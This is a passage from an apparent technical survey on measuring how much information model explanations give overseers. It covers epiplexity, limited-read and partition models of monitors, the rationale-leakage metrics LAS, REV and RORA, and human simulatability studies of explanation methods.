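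They consider programs that assign a probability to every possible value of the data X, and that can compute these probabilities, and draw samples from them, within a time limit T. To describe the data with such a program P, one first writes down the program, which takes |P| bits, and then encodes the data using its probabilities, which takes log₂ 1/P(X) bits. Let P* be the program within the time limit that makes the expected total shortest:

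P* = argmin over P of { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

The *epiplexity* of the data is S_T(X) = |P*|, the length of the program P*. The *time-bounded entropy* is H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the expected loss that remains under P*.

For example, suppose the data is a million bits long. A 100-bit program that treats all strings as equally likely has a loss of 1,000,000 bits, for a total of 1,000,100. A 50,000-bit program captures enough regularities to reduce the loss to 700,000 bits, for a total of 750,000. A 400,000-bit program reduces the loss to 590,000 bits, for a total of 990,000. The 50,000-bit program gives the smallest total, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 700,000 bits.

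If the 50,000-bit program runs too slowly for the time limit, the 400,000-bit program becomes the best one, and the epiplexity rises to 400,000 bits. An observer with less time may have to learn more, because shorter programs can take too long to run.

Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator has time-bounded entropy nearly equal to its full length and epiplexity barely above a constant. This matches the intuition that such output contains plenty of noise and nothing to learn.

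Finzi and colleagues also measured both quantities on cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The first row determines the last one, so the Shannon entropy of the last row given the first is zero for all three rules.

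Rule 15 produces a simple periodic pattern, which the models soon predicted almost perfectly, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. With rule 30, the loss never improved, which meant maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly during training, which gave high epiplexity and medium time-bounded entropy.

In a further experiment with rule 54, some models predicted the last row directly while others worked through the intermediate rows. With little computing power, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose as they learned more of the patterns the rule produces. Above a certain amount of computing power, working through the rows suddenly worked better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues consider this uncommon, and expect that more computation usually reveals more structure in natural data.

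The simplest way to estimate epiplexity is to take the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 3 bits per token to 2 over a million tokens, the estimate is 500,000 bits. Finzi and colleagues do not consider this method rigorous, partly because it subtracts one upper bound from another. Their stricter method trains a student model on text sampled from a teacher model and adds up the divergence between their predictions at each step. The stricter method usually takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simple method typically gives estimates several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

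Finzi and colleagues object that V-information limits how long a prediction rule may run but ignores how long it takes to find the rule. Their own definition only partly avoids this problem. If an opponent always encrypts with the same secret 128-bit key, a program with the key built in is only 128 bits longer than one without it, so it can give the shortest total description even if nobody could ever discover the key. Their practical estimates are more realistic because they count training time toward the limit.

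Epiplexity counts all structure, relevant or not, which is a larger difficulty for judging explanations. Padding a set of explanations with varied, well-written passages of history would probably raise its epiplexity, even if the history were unrelated to the model's answers. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version, in which the program describes a target Y with the help of X. However, subtracting one conditional time-bounded entropy from another, as V-information does with its losses, can give a misleading result.

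Suppose the best program without the explanations is 1,000 bits long and predicts a set of answers perfectly. With the explanations, a 10-bit program predicts them with a total loss of 100 bits. The explanations reduce the full description (program plus loss) from 1,000 bits to 110, but they raise the time-bounded entropy from 0 to 100 bits. Subtracting the entropy with the explanations from the entropy without them would therefore give these very helpful explanations a value of −100 bits.

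### A fixed number of reads

An overseer may have plenty of computing power but too little time to read everything. Wu (2026), in *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources*, models stored information as a set of cells that hold one bit each, of which a reader may look at no more than r. The reader can choose each cell in light of what the earlier ones contained, and can do any amount of computation along the way. The information available about a target Z is

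Avail_r(Z;Q) = max over d of I(Z; tr_d(Q)).

Here Q is the full content of the cells, d is a reading procedure that uses at most r reads, and tr_d(Q) is the transcript of which cells the reader looked at and what it found. Taking the maximum assumes that the reader uses the best procedure. Each read reveals at most one bit, so r reads reveal at most r bits.

Suppose an explanation has k lines, each containing an independent fair bit. The answer is the parity of these bits, which is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. If k = 4 and the overseer has read 1, 0 and 1, the answer equals the remaining bit. That bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the overseer knows no more about the answer than it did before reading any lines.

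The same thing happens whichever three lines the overseer picks and whatever they contain, because the unread line is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Three reads therefore give zero bits, and the fourth gives the whole bit. In general, an overseer learns nothing about the answer until it has read all k lines, so with 100 lines it could read 99 and still only guess.

With k = 2, this has the same structure as the example in which logistic regression had to predict the exclusive-or of two coins. Logistic regression couldn't combine the two coins it was given. This overseer could combine them but sees only one.

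The author can solve this problem by replacing the last line with the parity of all k original lines, so the overseer needs to read only that line. The new text contains the same information, since the missing bit can be worked out from the parity and the other lines. Real explanations are more repetitive than independent coin flips, so cutting a reasoning trace short need not be this damaging.

Storing one answer where the overseer will see it takes negligible space here, but doing so for many possible questions takes a lot. Wu considers N independent yes/no facts and a reader who may want to know whether all the facts in some chosen group hold. With 20 facts and 20 reads, 20 cells are enough. If the reader gets only one read, every group needs its own cell, which takes over a million cells. With r reads, the storage needed is on the order of r × 2^(N/r), so two reads would reduce it to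 about 2,000 cells.

Limited reading also sets a minimum error rate. For a yes/no target with even odds, an overseer whose reads give at most half a bit must be wrong at least 11% of the time. The actual error rate can be much higher. Wu gives the example of a reader that looks at the right cell and then reports the opposite of its contents, so every answer is wrong even though the available information is complete. In the terms used for explanations, I(Z;Q) is the information contained, Avail_r is the usable information, and this reader's realised gain is negative.

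### What an observer can tell apart

More time or more reads would not help an overseer that can't perceive the relevant difference. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes an observer by a *partition*, which divides the situations it could face into groups. The observer can't tell situations in the same group apart. Anything it computes from what it perceives, including a verdict or a warning, must therefore be the same for every situation in a group.

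In Mahran's worked example, the situations are solutions to a problem. Each solution has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, which makes 20 combinations. A judge that reads only the final answer sorts these into ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. If its marking instructions refer only to the final answer, the judge can't distinguish valid reasoning from flawed reasoning, however long the instructions are.

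The judge and another monitor that reads only the reasoning can together separate all 20 combinations. Their combined partition, or *join*, puts two situations in the same group only if every observer does. By Mahran's criterion, adding a monitor lets the observers distinguish more pairs of situations exactly when it separates at least one pair that every existing observer confuses.

The monitor in this example is much cruder than the judge, since its partition has only two groups. A monitor that reports whether the final answer is odd or even also has two groups, but it adds nothing because the judge already separates odd answers from even ones. Mahran likewise concludes that asking one judge repeatedly adds nothing, since every sample has the same partition. Observers can't discover the distinctions they miss by examining themselves, because two situations they confuse seem to them like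 one situation seen twice.

The criterion gives a yes or no rather than an amount, and it does not depend on any target. If all 20 combinations are equally likely, the monitor that reads the reasoning adds one bit about whether the reasoning is valid and none about whether the final answer is 7, but it passes the criterion whichever of these is the target. A monitor that separates only one irrelevant pair also passes.

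Conversely, a monitor can be necessary even if adding it doesn't improve any prediction yet. Suppose k monitors each read a different line of the parity explanation. Each passes the criterion when it is added, because it reads a bit that the others don't, but the first k − 1 together provide no information about the answer. Testing monitors one at a time and discarding those that don't improve predictions would therefore remove all of them.

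Mahran counts any way an input can affect the output as perception, including plain copying. A system that can repeat an encrypted message word for word therefore distinguishes it from every other message, even if the system cannot decrypt it. The partition limits what an overseer could do even with unlimited computation, but Mahran does not model whether the overseer can compute the right reply. The partitions are also exact, whereas a tired reader may notice an error one time and miss it the next.

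### How they compare with V-information

V-information includes several of these bounds as special cases. Wu points out that available information is V-information for the family of rules that read at most r cells and then output any probabilities. For an observer with a partition, V would contain every rule that gives the same probabilities throughout a group. For limited running time, V would contain every program that finishes within the limit. Epiplexity is not a special case of V-information because it depends on the rule's length as well as its loss.

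| Theory | Must one name a target? | Can one estimate it? | Does it separate structure from noise? | Overseer it describes best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-information | Yes | Yes, by training predictors | No | A trained predictor of a known type |
| Pseudoentropy | No | Only by proof, under unproven assumptions | No | Any program with limited running time |
| Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy | No, except in the conditional version | Roughly, from training runs | Yes | A model learning from a large dataset |
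| Information under limited reads | Yes | Exactly in small cases | No | A reader who can check only a few passages |
| Partitions | No | By listing cases, if there are few | No | A monitor that cannot see some differences |

For pseudoentropy, a test that tells a source apart from coin flips shows that the source is not fully random to efficient observers, but if every test tried so far fails, a better one may still exist. Wu's measure is hard to compute for ordinary text because there are so many possible reading procedures. There are more than 20 quadrillion ways to choose 10 lines from 200, and even more procedures if the choice of each line can depend on the earlier ones. For partitions, Mahran acknowledges that testing every pair of situations is infeasible, but does not work out how many tests an evaluator would need to find a pair that an observer confuses.

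Epiplexity is easier to estimate, but estimating it is slow because it involves whole training runs. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that the estimators do not naturally provide a low-compute signal for each batch of training data. The estimators also describe datasets, so an overseer could not use them to choose which of two explanations for the same answer to read.

Separating structure from noise could still matter when an overseer has to learn from explanations over time. V-information depends only on the loss that the best rule for using the explanations achieves, so two sets of explanations may have the same V-information even if the best rule for one fits in a sentence and the best rule for the other takes a book. An overseer learning from a few examples would probably find the one-sentence rule and miss the book-length one.

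Lack of knowledge is harder to describe with any of these theories. An overseer who does not know that pigs are omnivores may have enough time, read every line of the explanation, and see every difference between the cases, and still be unable to predict the model's answer.

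## How many bits does a written explanation add for a trained evaluator?

Suppose a model answers a four-option question and explains, "The answer is B because B is right." An overseer who would otherwise give each option equal probability has a log loss of 2 bits without the explanation and zero with it. The explanation therefore adds 2 bits of information beyond the question (its conditional V-information), but gives no reason for choosing B.

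V-information is correct by its own definition when an explanation states the answer, because the answer is the target. But researchers usually want to know whether an explanation gives reasons, and this label leakage makes that hard to tell. Between 2020 and 2024, three groups developed scores for written explanations, or rationales, that try to discount leakage. Each group used trained language models in place of the overseer. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so their results are dated, but later measures face the same difficulties.

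### Separating the explanations that leak

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a language model, called a simulator, to predict another model's answer from an input and an explanation. The simulator's accuracy alone can be misleading, because it may be high when the answer is easy to guess from the input or when the explanation gives the answer away.

To allow for easy inputs, they subtract the simulator's accuracy without the explanation. To allow for leakage, they also have the simulator predict the answer from the explanation alone. An explanation counts as leaking if this prediction is right. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score, or LAS, is then

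LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁),

where LAS₁ is the average gain in accuracy among the leaking explanations and LAS₀ is the average gain among the others.

Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations leak. Those 90 raise the simulator's accuracy from 70% to 100%, and the other 10 lower it from 60% to 50%. The average gain over all 100 is 26 points, but LAS weights the two groups equally, so it is (30 − 10)/2 = 10 points.

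Equal weighting stops the leaking explanations from dominating the score, but it can give a small number of cases a lot of influence. In e-SNLI, which adds human-written explanations to the SNLI sentence pairs, about 97% of the explanations leaked by this test. The remaining 3%, roughly 300 of 9,800 test cases, would determine half the score.

The test for leakage also flags explanations that give a reason. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a girl running and the second says a boy runs into a wall. The explanation for the label "contradiction" was "A girl is not a boy." It doesn't mention the label, but it counted as leaking because the simulator could predict the label from it. Hase and colleagues do not consider leakage a fault in itself, and they expect most good explanations to leak.

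The explained models and the main simulator were versions of T5 with 220 million parameters. On common-sense questions, the simulator predicted 92.3% of answers correctly with one system's explanations and 90.1% with explanations written by people. But the LAS score was −1.3 points for the system's explanations and 14.7 for the human ones. Most of the system's apparent success came from leakage and from questions whose answers were easy to predict without an explanation.

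The scores were not very stable. Human explanations of SNLI scored between 1.7 and 5.3 points when Hase and colleagues retrained the models from different random starting points. When they used RoBERTa-Large, another language model, as the simulator, the same explanations scored −1.1, which was not clearly different from zero.

Three of the researchers also did the simulator's task on 600 cases. Their results correlated with the simulator's at 0.53 for which explanations leaked, but at only 0.29 for the gains on single cases. This was partly because people could often predict an answer from the input alone when the simulator couldn't, so the explanation had nothing to add.

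Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations did not track LAS. Leakage was the best predictor of a high rating, so asking people which explanations they like is a poor way to screen it out.

### REV and the empty rationale

Accuracy shows whether a rationale points to an answer, but not how much information it adds. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) proposed a score based on log loss that compares each rationale with an empty one, which is a sentence that merely combines the question and the answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the empty rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

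The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect questions with correct answers and human-written rationales, and build an empty rationale for each question.
2. Train a baseline evaluator to produce the correct answer from the empty rationale.
3. Train a full evaluator to produce the correct answer from the empty rationale and the human-written one together.
4. For each rationale under test, build an empty rationale from the question and the answer that the rationale supports, which may be wrong.
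5. Find the log probability that each evaluator gives to that answer, and subtract the baseline evaluator's from the full evaluator's.

In symbols, the score for a question x, an answer y and a rationale r is

REV(x, y, r) = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y),

where b is the empty rationale, g is the full evaluator and g′ is the baseline evaluator. The score for a collection is the average over its cases.

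Suppose the baseline evaluator gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.4. The rationale being tested explains that cold air slows the growth of mould, and the full evaluator gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.8 after reading it. The rationale scores log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1 bit. A rationale that only repeated the empty one might leave the probability at 0.4 and score zero. One that recommended a sunny windowsill might lower it to 0.1 and score −2 bits.

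Chen, Brahman and colleagues used T5 Large for both evaluators and tested REV on the e-SNLI, ECQA, CoS-E and QuaRTz datasets. ECQA and CoS-E contain rationales for common-sense questions with five options, and QuaRTz has questions with two options about how one quantity affects another. The table gives the average scores, which may not be in bits because the unit depends on the base of the logarithm.

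| Dataset | Written by people | Model given the correct answer | Model that answers, then explains | Model that explains, then answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.560 |
| CoS-E | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| QuaRTz | 1.392 | 1.370 | 1.345 | 1.017 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The human-written rationales in CoS-E scored much lower than those in ECQA, which is consistent with earlier complaints about the quality of CoS-E. On CoS-E, a model given the correct answer wrote higher-scoring rationales than people did.

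Chen, Brahman and colleagues also scored the empty rationales themselves on ECQA. REV was low by definition, but LAS and RQ were high. RQ ("rationale quality") is an older metric that measures the gain in accuracy on the correct answer without adjusting for leakage.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found the same pattern on ECQA with a smaller T5 evaluator. LAS was higher for empty rationales, which give no reasons, than for human-written ones (0.425 versus 0.365). RQ was nearly equal, at 0.402 for empty rationales and 0.425 for human-written ones. REV was 0.013 for empty rationales and 0.284 for human-written ones.

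### How well REV agrees with people

For 230 ECQA questions, Chen, Brahman and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge the four kinds of rationale in the table. A rationale got −1 if the workers said it did not justify the answer. Otherwise, they rated how much information it added beyond the question and answer, from 0 (none) to 3 (enough).

The workers ranked the four kinds of rationale in the same order as REV. LAS and RQ ranked the model that explains before answering above the one that answers first, the reverse of the workers' order. This is modest evidence for REV because there were only four kinds to rank. The workers also judged the same quantity that REV is meant to measure, and nobody tested whether the rationales helped them predict what a model would do.

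Some evidence about single rationales comes from 250 written by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Crowdworkers had already judged whether each rationale supported the answer. REV agreed with their verdict 80% of the time, meaning it was positive when they said the rationale supported the answer and zero or negative when they said it didn't. LAS and RQ were zero for more than half of the rationales. For a single case, they measure only whether the prediction changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so they miss changes in confidence that leave the prediction the same.

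In another test, Chen, Brahman and colleagues took sentences from a knowledge base that mentioned the correct answer but were unrelated to the question. These averaged 0.26, compared with 1.14 for the human-written rationales, so REV usually separated the two, but not always. For a question about where to put a car near your house, the sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, almost as much as the human rationale at 0.48.

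### An answer that is already in the baseline

REV depends on the baseline evaluator being uncertain about an answer that the empty rationale already contains. The score can't exceed the baseline evaluator's log loss, because the full evaluator can't give the answer a probability above 1. If the baseline evaluator always extracted the answer with certainty, its loss would be zero and no rationale could score above zero, however good its reasons were.

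On QuaRTz, the baseline evaluator did worse than an even guess, even though its input contained the answer. An overseer who knows the two options can keep the loss to 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, by giving each equal probability. The human-written rationales scored 1.39 on average, so the baseline evaluator's average loss was at least 1.39.

A likely reason is that the evaluator had to write out the answer without a separate question to show which part of the sentence it was. For example, "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" could answer a question about where to keep mushrooms or about what to keep in the refrigerator. Part of a REV score may therefore come from the rationale helping the evaluator find the answer in the sentence, rather than from giving a reason for it.

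Jiang and colleagues criticise REV on these grounds. They argue that when the empty rationale reveals the label, hardly any uncertainty remains for a rationale to reduce. They tested this on StrategyQA, a set of true/false questions that require several steps of reasoning. The bare statement of the answer, such as "The answer is True", had a REV score of 0.147, while human-written lists of relevant facts scored −0.038.

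They also found that a rationale that only restated the question scored 0.436. The question was new to the evaluators, which had seen only the empty rationale, but a human overseer would already have it.

The same weakness may also explain the very low scores on e-SNLI. Chen, Brahman and colleagues attribute them to poor rationales, many of which follow a template such as "A implies B". But the empty rationales also state that one sentence implies, contradicts or is unrelated to the other, which is almost the label itself, so good rationales might have scored nearly as low.

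### Training an evaluator to disregard leaks

Jiang and colleagues go back to using the question as the baseline and try to discount the leak within the rationale. If X is the question, Y the answer, R the rationale and R_L the part of it that leaks, the quantity they want is

I_V(R∖R_L → Y | X),

where R∖R_L is the rationale without its leaking part. Leaks and reasons are often mixed together in the same sentence, so RORA approximates this quantity in three stages.

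In the first stage, Jiang and colleagues look for words that leak the answer. They train a small text classifier to predict the answer from the rationale alone. The classifier is too simple to follow an argument, so it relies mostly on shortcuts, such as the word "True" in "The answer is True". They then use a method called integrated gradients to divide each prediction among the words of the rationale. Finally, they average each word's contribution over the whole dataset and flag the words with the highest averages.

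In the second stage, T5 replaces the flagged words, writing one version of each rationale for every possible answer. Every version keeps the original correct answer as its label. In one example, the question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and the correct answer is True. If the rationale ends with "The answer is True", an edited version might end with "The answer is False" and still carry the label True. T5 usually restores flagged words that have little to do with the answer, so flagging a few too many does little harm.

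In the third stage, an evaluator trains on all the versions at once. The aim is to minimise the sum over the versions e of

L_e + λ (∂L_e/∂w)², evaluated at w = 1,

where L_e is the log loss on version e and w is a number that multiplies the evaluator's output scores. If the derivative is not zero, the evaluator could lower its loss on that version by being more or less confident. An evaluator that relied on the word "True" would do better with more confidence on one version and less on another, so it would incur a penalty. An evaluator that relied on facts common to all the versions could avoid the penalty. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

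Jiang and colleagues then score the unedited rationales. The RORA score is the average log probability that this evaluator gives to the correct answer, minus the average from another evaluator that sees only the question.

Blanking out the flagged words would be simpler, but the gaps can also leak information. In "Chuck Norris did ___ ride", for example, the missing word is probably "not". Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models learned to exploit such clues.

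On StrategyQA, they compared the measures on the human-written facts, the same facts followed by the answer, the empty rationale, and the answer by itself:

| Measure | Facts | Facts plus answer | Empty rationale | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without the leak removal | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
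| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

Without the leak removal, RORA estimates ordinary conditional V-information. Adding the answer raised that estimate more than fivefold but hardly changed RORA. LAS was undefined in two columns because every rationale leaked, which left the non-leaking group empty.

RORA removed the leak less completely on ECQA. It scored 1.30 for the human-written rationales and 0.025 for the bare answer, but 0.325 for the empty rationales, a quarter of the score for the human-written ones.

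The result also depends on the strength of the penalty. With a weak penalty, facts followed by the answer still scored higher than the facts alone. With a very strong penalty, every score fell towards zero because the evaluator had stopped using the reasons as well as the leaks. Jiang and colleagues found that the rankings were stable across a fairly wide range in between.

Crowdworkers rated rationales that four language models wrote for 229 StrategyQA questions, using a scale from −1 to 3 like the one used for REV. GPT-4's rationales scored highest in both the ratings (2.69) and RORA (0.283), followed by those of GPT-3.5, Llama2-7B and Flan-T5 Large. RQ and RORA without leak removal also ranked the models in this order, so the agreement with human ratings does not show that leak removal works.

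The scores for single rationales are better evidence. Their correlation with the human ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. A correlation of 0.36 leaves about 87% of the variation in the ratings unexplained, so RORA is better suited to comparing large sets of rationales than to judging a single one.

### What these scores measure

The comparison text determines what counts as new information. In *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2023) compared explanations with random noise. To generate each explanation, they gave ChatGPT two sentences and their label, and asked it to complete a sentence beginning "The label is". Their score is the V-information, in nats, that the explanation has about the label. Because the comparison is with noise, the score includes everything the explanation reveals about the label, even the label itself and whatever was already obvious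 from the question.

RORA gives no credit for leaks, which amounts to restricting V to rules that ignore them. A real overseer can use a leak, so a RORA score can be far below the usable information about the answer. The overseer in the opening example could use all 2 bits of "The answer is B because B is right", but an ideal version of RORA would score it zero.

If the overseer has already seen the model's answer, neither the leak nor the rest of the explanation helps predict that answer, because no uncertainty about it remains. To test whether the reasons help such an overseer, a researcher has to change the prediction target, for example to the model's answer to a different question.

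LAS also differs from RQ and RORA in its target, using the explained model's own answers rather than the correct ones. Suppose a model classifies whales as fish, but its rationale includes the facts that they breathe air and nurse their young. The rationale could score highly on RQ or RORA because it would help an evaluator reach the correct answer, "mammal", but it would mislead an overseer trying to predict the model's answer.

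REV lies between the two. Its evaluators learn from correct answers but can score a rationale for any answer, so a rationale for a wrong answer can score well. In one test, Chen, Brahman and colleagues added random noise to a model's input and asked what is likely to happen if you do housework all day. The correct answer was "get tired", but the model answered "backache", which it explained as being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line. This scored 1.33. Without the noise, the model answered correctly and its explanation scored 1.36.

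The step-by-step rationales of GPT-3 and LaMDA, a model from Google, showed something similar. GPT-3 answered 77% of the common-sense questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA's rationales had the higher average REV score, 0.99 compared with 0.92. This is not a problem for an overseer who wants to predict the model's answer, because a rationale for a wrong answer can still reveal that answer. But the overseer can't rely on the score to judge whether the answer is right.

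All of these results also come from particular fine-tuned networks. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the T5 evaluators in RORA with DeBERTa, a different language model, the score of the StrategyQA facts rose from 0.115 to 0.381. But when Chen, Brahman and colleagues tried four different networks for REV, the order of the four kinds of rationale on ECQA stayed the same. So rankings may carry over to other evaluators more often than scores do.

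### Measures from 2025 and 2026

*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) estimates the usable information in rationales for seven datasets, and finds a correlation of 0.895 between these estimates and the average length of the rationales. Five of the seven estimates lie between −0.002 and 0.005, so the correlation depends mostly on the other two, which are 0.178 for a set of school maths problems and −0.222 for a set of film reviews. True V-information can't be negative, so the figure for film reviews must reflect an error in the estimate.

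*Chart-RVR* (2025), a paper on answering questions about charts, uses an existing model with 72 billion parameters as the evaluator instead of training one. It scores a rationale by taking the log probability the model assigns to the correct answer given the chart and the rationale, then subtracting the log probability given the chart alone. Ordinary step-by-step rationales lowered the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. A rationale could score well just by stating the answer, because the only baseline is the chart without a rationale.

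Other papers keep REV's idea of new information but ask a language model to judge it directly. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), GPT-4o lists whatever a rationale contains beyond the hypothesis it is meant to support. If the list has at least one item, the rationale counts as informative. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), a study of misinformation detection, has a language model rate from 1 to 5 how much new knowledge a rationale adds to the claim. These judgements take much less work than training evaluators, but they measure novelty without checking whether it helps anyone predict an answer, so a single irrelevant fact could pass the GPT-4o test.

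Long reasoning traces can also leak the answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a detector to find where a trace states the answer, then recomputes its scores without the affected cases. This check does not cover rationales that reveal the answer without stating it.

*READER* (2026) describes a system that decides whether a person or an AI wrote a text and explains its verdict. A separate BERT model scored 0.9997 out of 1 at recovering the verdict from the explanation alone. It still scored 0.9982 after the researchers removed the words "AI" and "HUMAN" from the explanations.

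The remaining words could be real reasons, such as a description of the text's style, or stock phrases that READER attaches to each verdict. In either case, BERT would recover the verdict equally well, and the explanations would count as leaking in the LAS test, just as "A girl is not a boy" did.

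## How much do explanations help people predict a model?

Researchers measure how much an explanation helps people by asking them to predict a model's outputs with and without it. The *simulatability gain*, a form of realised gain, is their accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. If people correctly predict 63% of a model's outputs without explanations and 72% with them, the gain is 9 percentage points.

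### Designing a fair test

In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output, and then predicts the model's output for a changed input, as in the question about pork belly. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests under four rules that earlier studies had not combined.

Hase and Bansal's first rule is that the explanation must not reveal the answer. LIME, a popular method, includes the model's predicted probability in its explanation, so anyone who sees the explanation beside the input can copy the prediction. They therefore explained some inputs and tested people on others. In the forward test, participants studied 16 explained examples and then predicted the model's output for new inputs. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an explanation for the original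 input and predicted the model's output for an edited version.

The baseline also has to include everything except the explanations, because participants learn something about a model just from seeing 16 of its decisions. So they first studied the same examples without explanations and made a round of predictions.

The third rule is to balance right and wrong outputs. One of the models classified film reviews as positive or negative and was right about 81% of the time. A participant who ignored the model and judged every review correctly would have matched about 81% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, so this strategy would match only 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the model's output, so always answering "no change" would also be right 50% of the time.

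Finally, participants had to make a prediction for every input. If they could skip some, a method whose explanations apply to only a few inputs would look better than it is.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that these participants always predicted first without explanations and then with them, so practice alone could raise the second score. Hong and Roth used the same order. Colin and colleagues instead tested each condition on different people. This removes the practice effect, but it takes more participants because some people are better at the task than others.

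They also added a control group that saw uninformative explanations, which were heat maps computed from the image without using the model. If explanations helped only by keeping people attentive, these heat maps would help too.

### Five methods for text and tables

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses. One task used the film reviews, and the other used census-style records, from which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

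The five methods explain predictions differently. LIME lists the features that most affect the prediction for inputs near the given one, each with a weight. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the prediction when it applies, such as that a certain word is present. Prototype shows the most similar typical case that the model has learned. Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the prediction flips. Composite combines the other four.

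The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The columns for film reviews and income records combine both kinds of test, and the last two columns group the same responses by test.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
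| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only LIME on income records and Prototype in the counterfactual test had effects distinguishable from zero. Even these effects are uncertain, because 20 comparisons at the 5% level will produce one significant result on average when no method works.

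The other 18 results don't show that the explanations were useless. The interval for Composite on film reviews, for example, runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15. Participants in the forward test also couldn't look back at the explained examples while making predictions, and some said they struggled to remember what they had learned.

An accurate explanation can fail to help people predict a model. In one counterfactual question, the model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others, and the model classified it as negative. Anchor's rule applies only when "bittersweet" is present, so it gave participants no basis for predicting what would happen without it.

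Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite got the highest ratings on both tasks, although Composite had no clear effect on accuracy. Hase and Bansal then checked whether people predicted better after explanations they had rated more highly. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 points on income records. They found no evidence that ratings predict helpfulness, though a small relationship remains possible.

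### Heat maps in three scenarios

Colin and colleagues tested six methods that produce heat maps of the image regions that mattered most to a classifier. They collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants saw five images with the classifier's outputs and the heat maps, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heat maps. They did this three times and could consult the earlier examples while predicting. About 240 people per scenario remained after screening, or roughly 30 for each method or control.

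In the first scenario, a classifier used the background instead of the animal to tell huskies from wolves. Participants without heat maps predicted its output correctly 62% of the time on average, compared with 82% for those given heat maps from Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of the image. Two other methods, Occlusion and SmoothGrad, also improved accuracy significantly.

The second scenario used leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart. Average accuracy was 75% without heat maps and 85% with the best method, Saliency. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients also helped significantly. Saliency had been one of the least useful methods for the huskies and wolves.

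In the third scenario, a classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes. No method helped participants, who averaged 60% without heat maps and between 54% and 60% with them.

Colin and colleagues summarise each result as accuracy with explanations divided by accuracy without them. Grad-CAM scored 1.34 on huskies and wolves, and Saliency scored 1.13 on leaves. These ratios are hard to compare across scenarios because they depend on the baseline accuracy. With a baseline of 75%, even perfect predictions would score only 1.33.

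To find out why the methods failed on foxes, they measured faithfulness by deleting the pixels that each heat map marked as important and recording how far the classifier's score fell. More faithful methods were, if anything, slightly less useful. Simpler heat maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but complexity didn't explain the failure on foxes either.

They found a stronger relationship with how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. A heat map can show that the classifier uses a fox's ears without showing whether it uses their shape, colour or size. If the ears of both species look alike, a participant who knows that the classifier uses the ears still doesn't know which feature of them matters. This account of the failure is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across three datasets. A direct test would be to add the missing information in words and see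 whether predictions improve.

Both studies are about earlier models and methods, namely small classifiers explained with weights, rules, examples and heat maps. Written reasoning from a language model could be easier to use or more misleading, so it needs its own tests.

### Can people follow a model's written reasoning?

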